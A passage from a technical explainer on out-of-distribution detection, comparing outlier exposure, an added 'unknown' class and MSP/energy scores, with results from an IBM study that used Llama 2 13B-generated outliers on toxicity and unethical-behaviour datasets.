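| Headline about a stadium subsidy (ID) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Review of a film about a boxer (OOD) | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

The added class ranks the headline as more familiar, while outlier exposure ranks the review as more familiar. Training the energy score with outliers leads to the same ideal ranking as the added class. In the image experiments, though, all these methods performed similarly when trained in the same way.

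The ranking by $q(x)$ is optimal only if later OOD inputs resemble the training outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, because they resemble cups, but it missed many hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits, but it also reduced accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes by more than 10 percent. A sentiment classifier trained to be unsure about everything except film reviews might similarly become worse at labelling book reviews.

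The added class has done well on text when the outliers were well chosen. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, a team from IBM Research generated the outliers with a large language model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on two ID classes and an extra class for these texts. The MSP and energy scores came from a two-class model trained only on ID texts. The last column gives results for the added class when it was trained on real examples from the OOD dataset. All figures are FPR95 in percent.

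| ID texts | OOD texts | MSP | Energy | Added class, generated outliers | Added class, real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | Maths problems | 100 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SST-2 | 92.3 | 70.4 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| | ToxiGen, subtle toxicity | 92.8 | 84.9 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| BeaverTails, unethical behaviour | Maths problems | 91.4 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 92.5 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
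| | Discrimination and hate speech | 93.4 | 92.9 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

MSP and energy often differ widely here even though the model has only two classes, so the sum of the two logits must have varied a good deal between texts. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to keep that sum nearly constant.

The team wrote a separate prompt to generate outliers for each test set, an advantage that a deployed system would lack. The prompt for SST-2 asked for film reviews, and the one for ToxiGen asked for subtly toxic remarks about minorities. A model trained on generated maths problems and toxic remarks also detected programming problems, a kind of outlier absent from its training, with an FPR95 of zero, but programming problems are very different from ordinary comments.

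The extra class can also reduce accuracy on the original task. In the test with sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on ID texts dropped from 83.5 to 68.9 percent. The team avoided this by using the original classifier to predict the labels and training a second copy only to separate ID from OOD. On Civil Comments, the pair had an FPR95 of 8.1 percent for SST-2 and 14.5 percent for ToxiGen.

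Some of the misses were harmless. The three-class model gave 145 ToxiGen texts a toxicity label instead of marking them as OOD, and 111 of those labels were correct. Rejecting all 145 texts would have avoided 34 wrong labels but discarded 111 correct ones.
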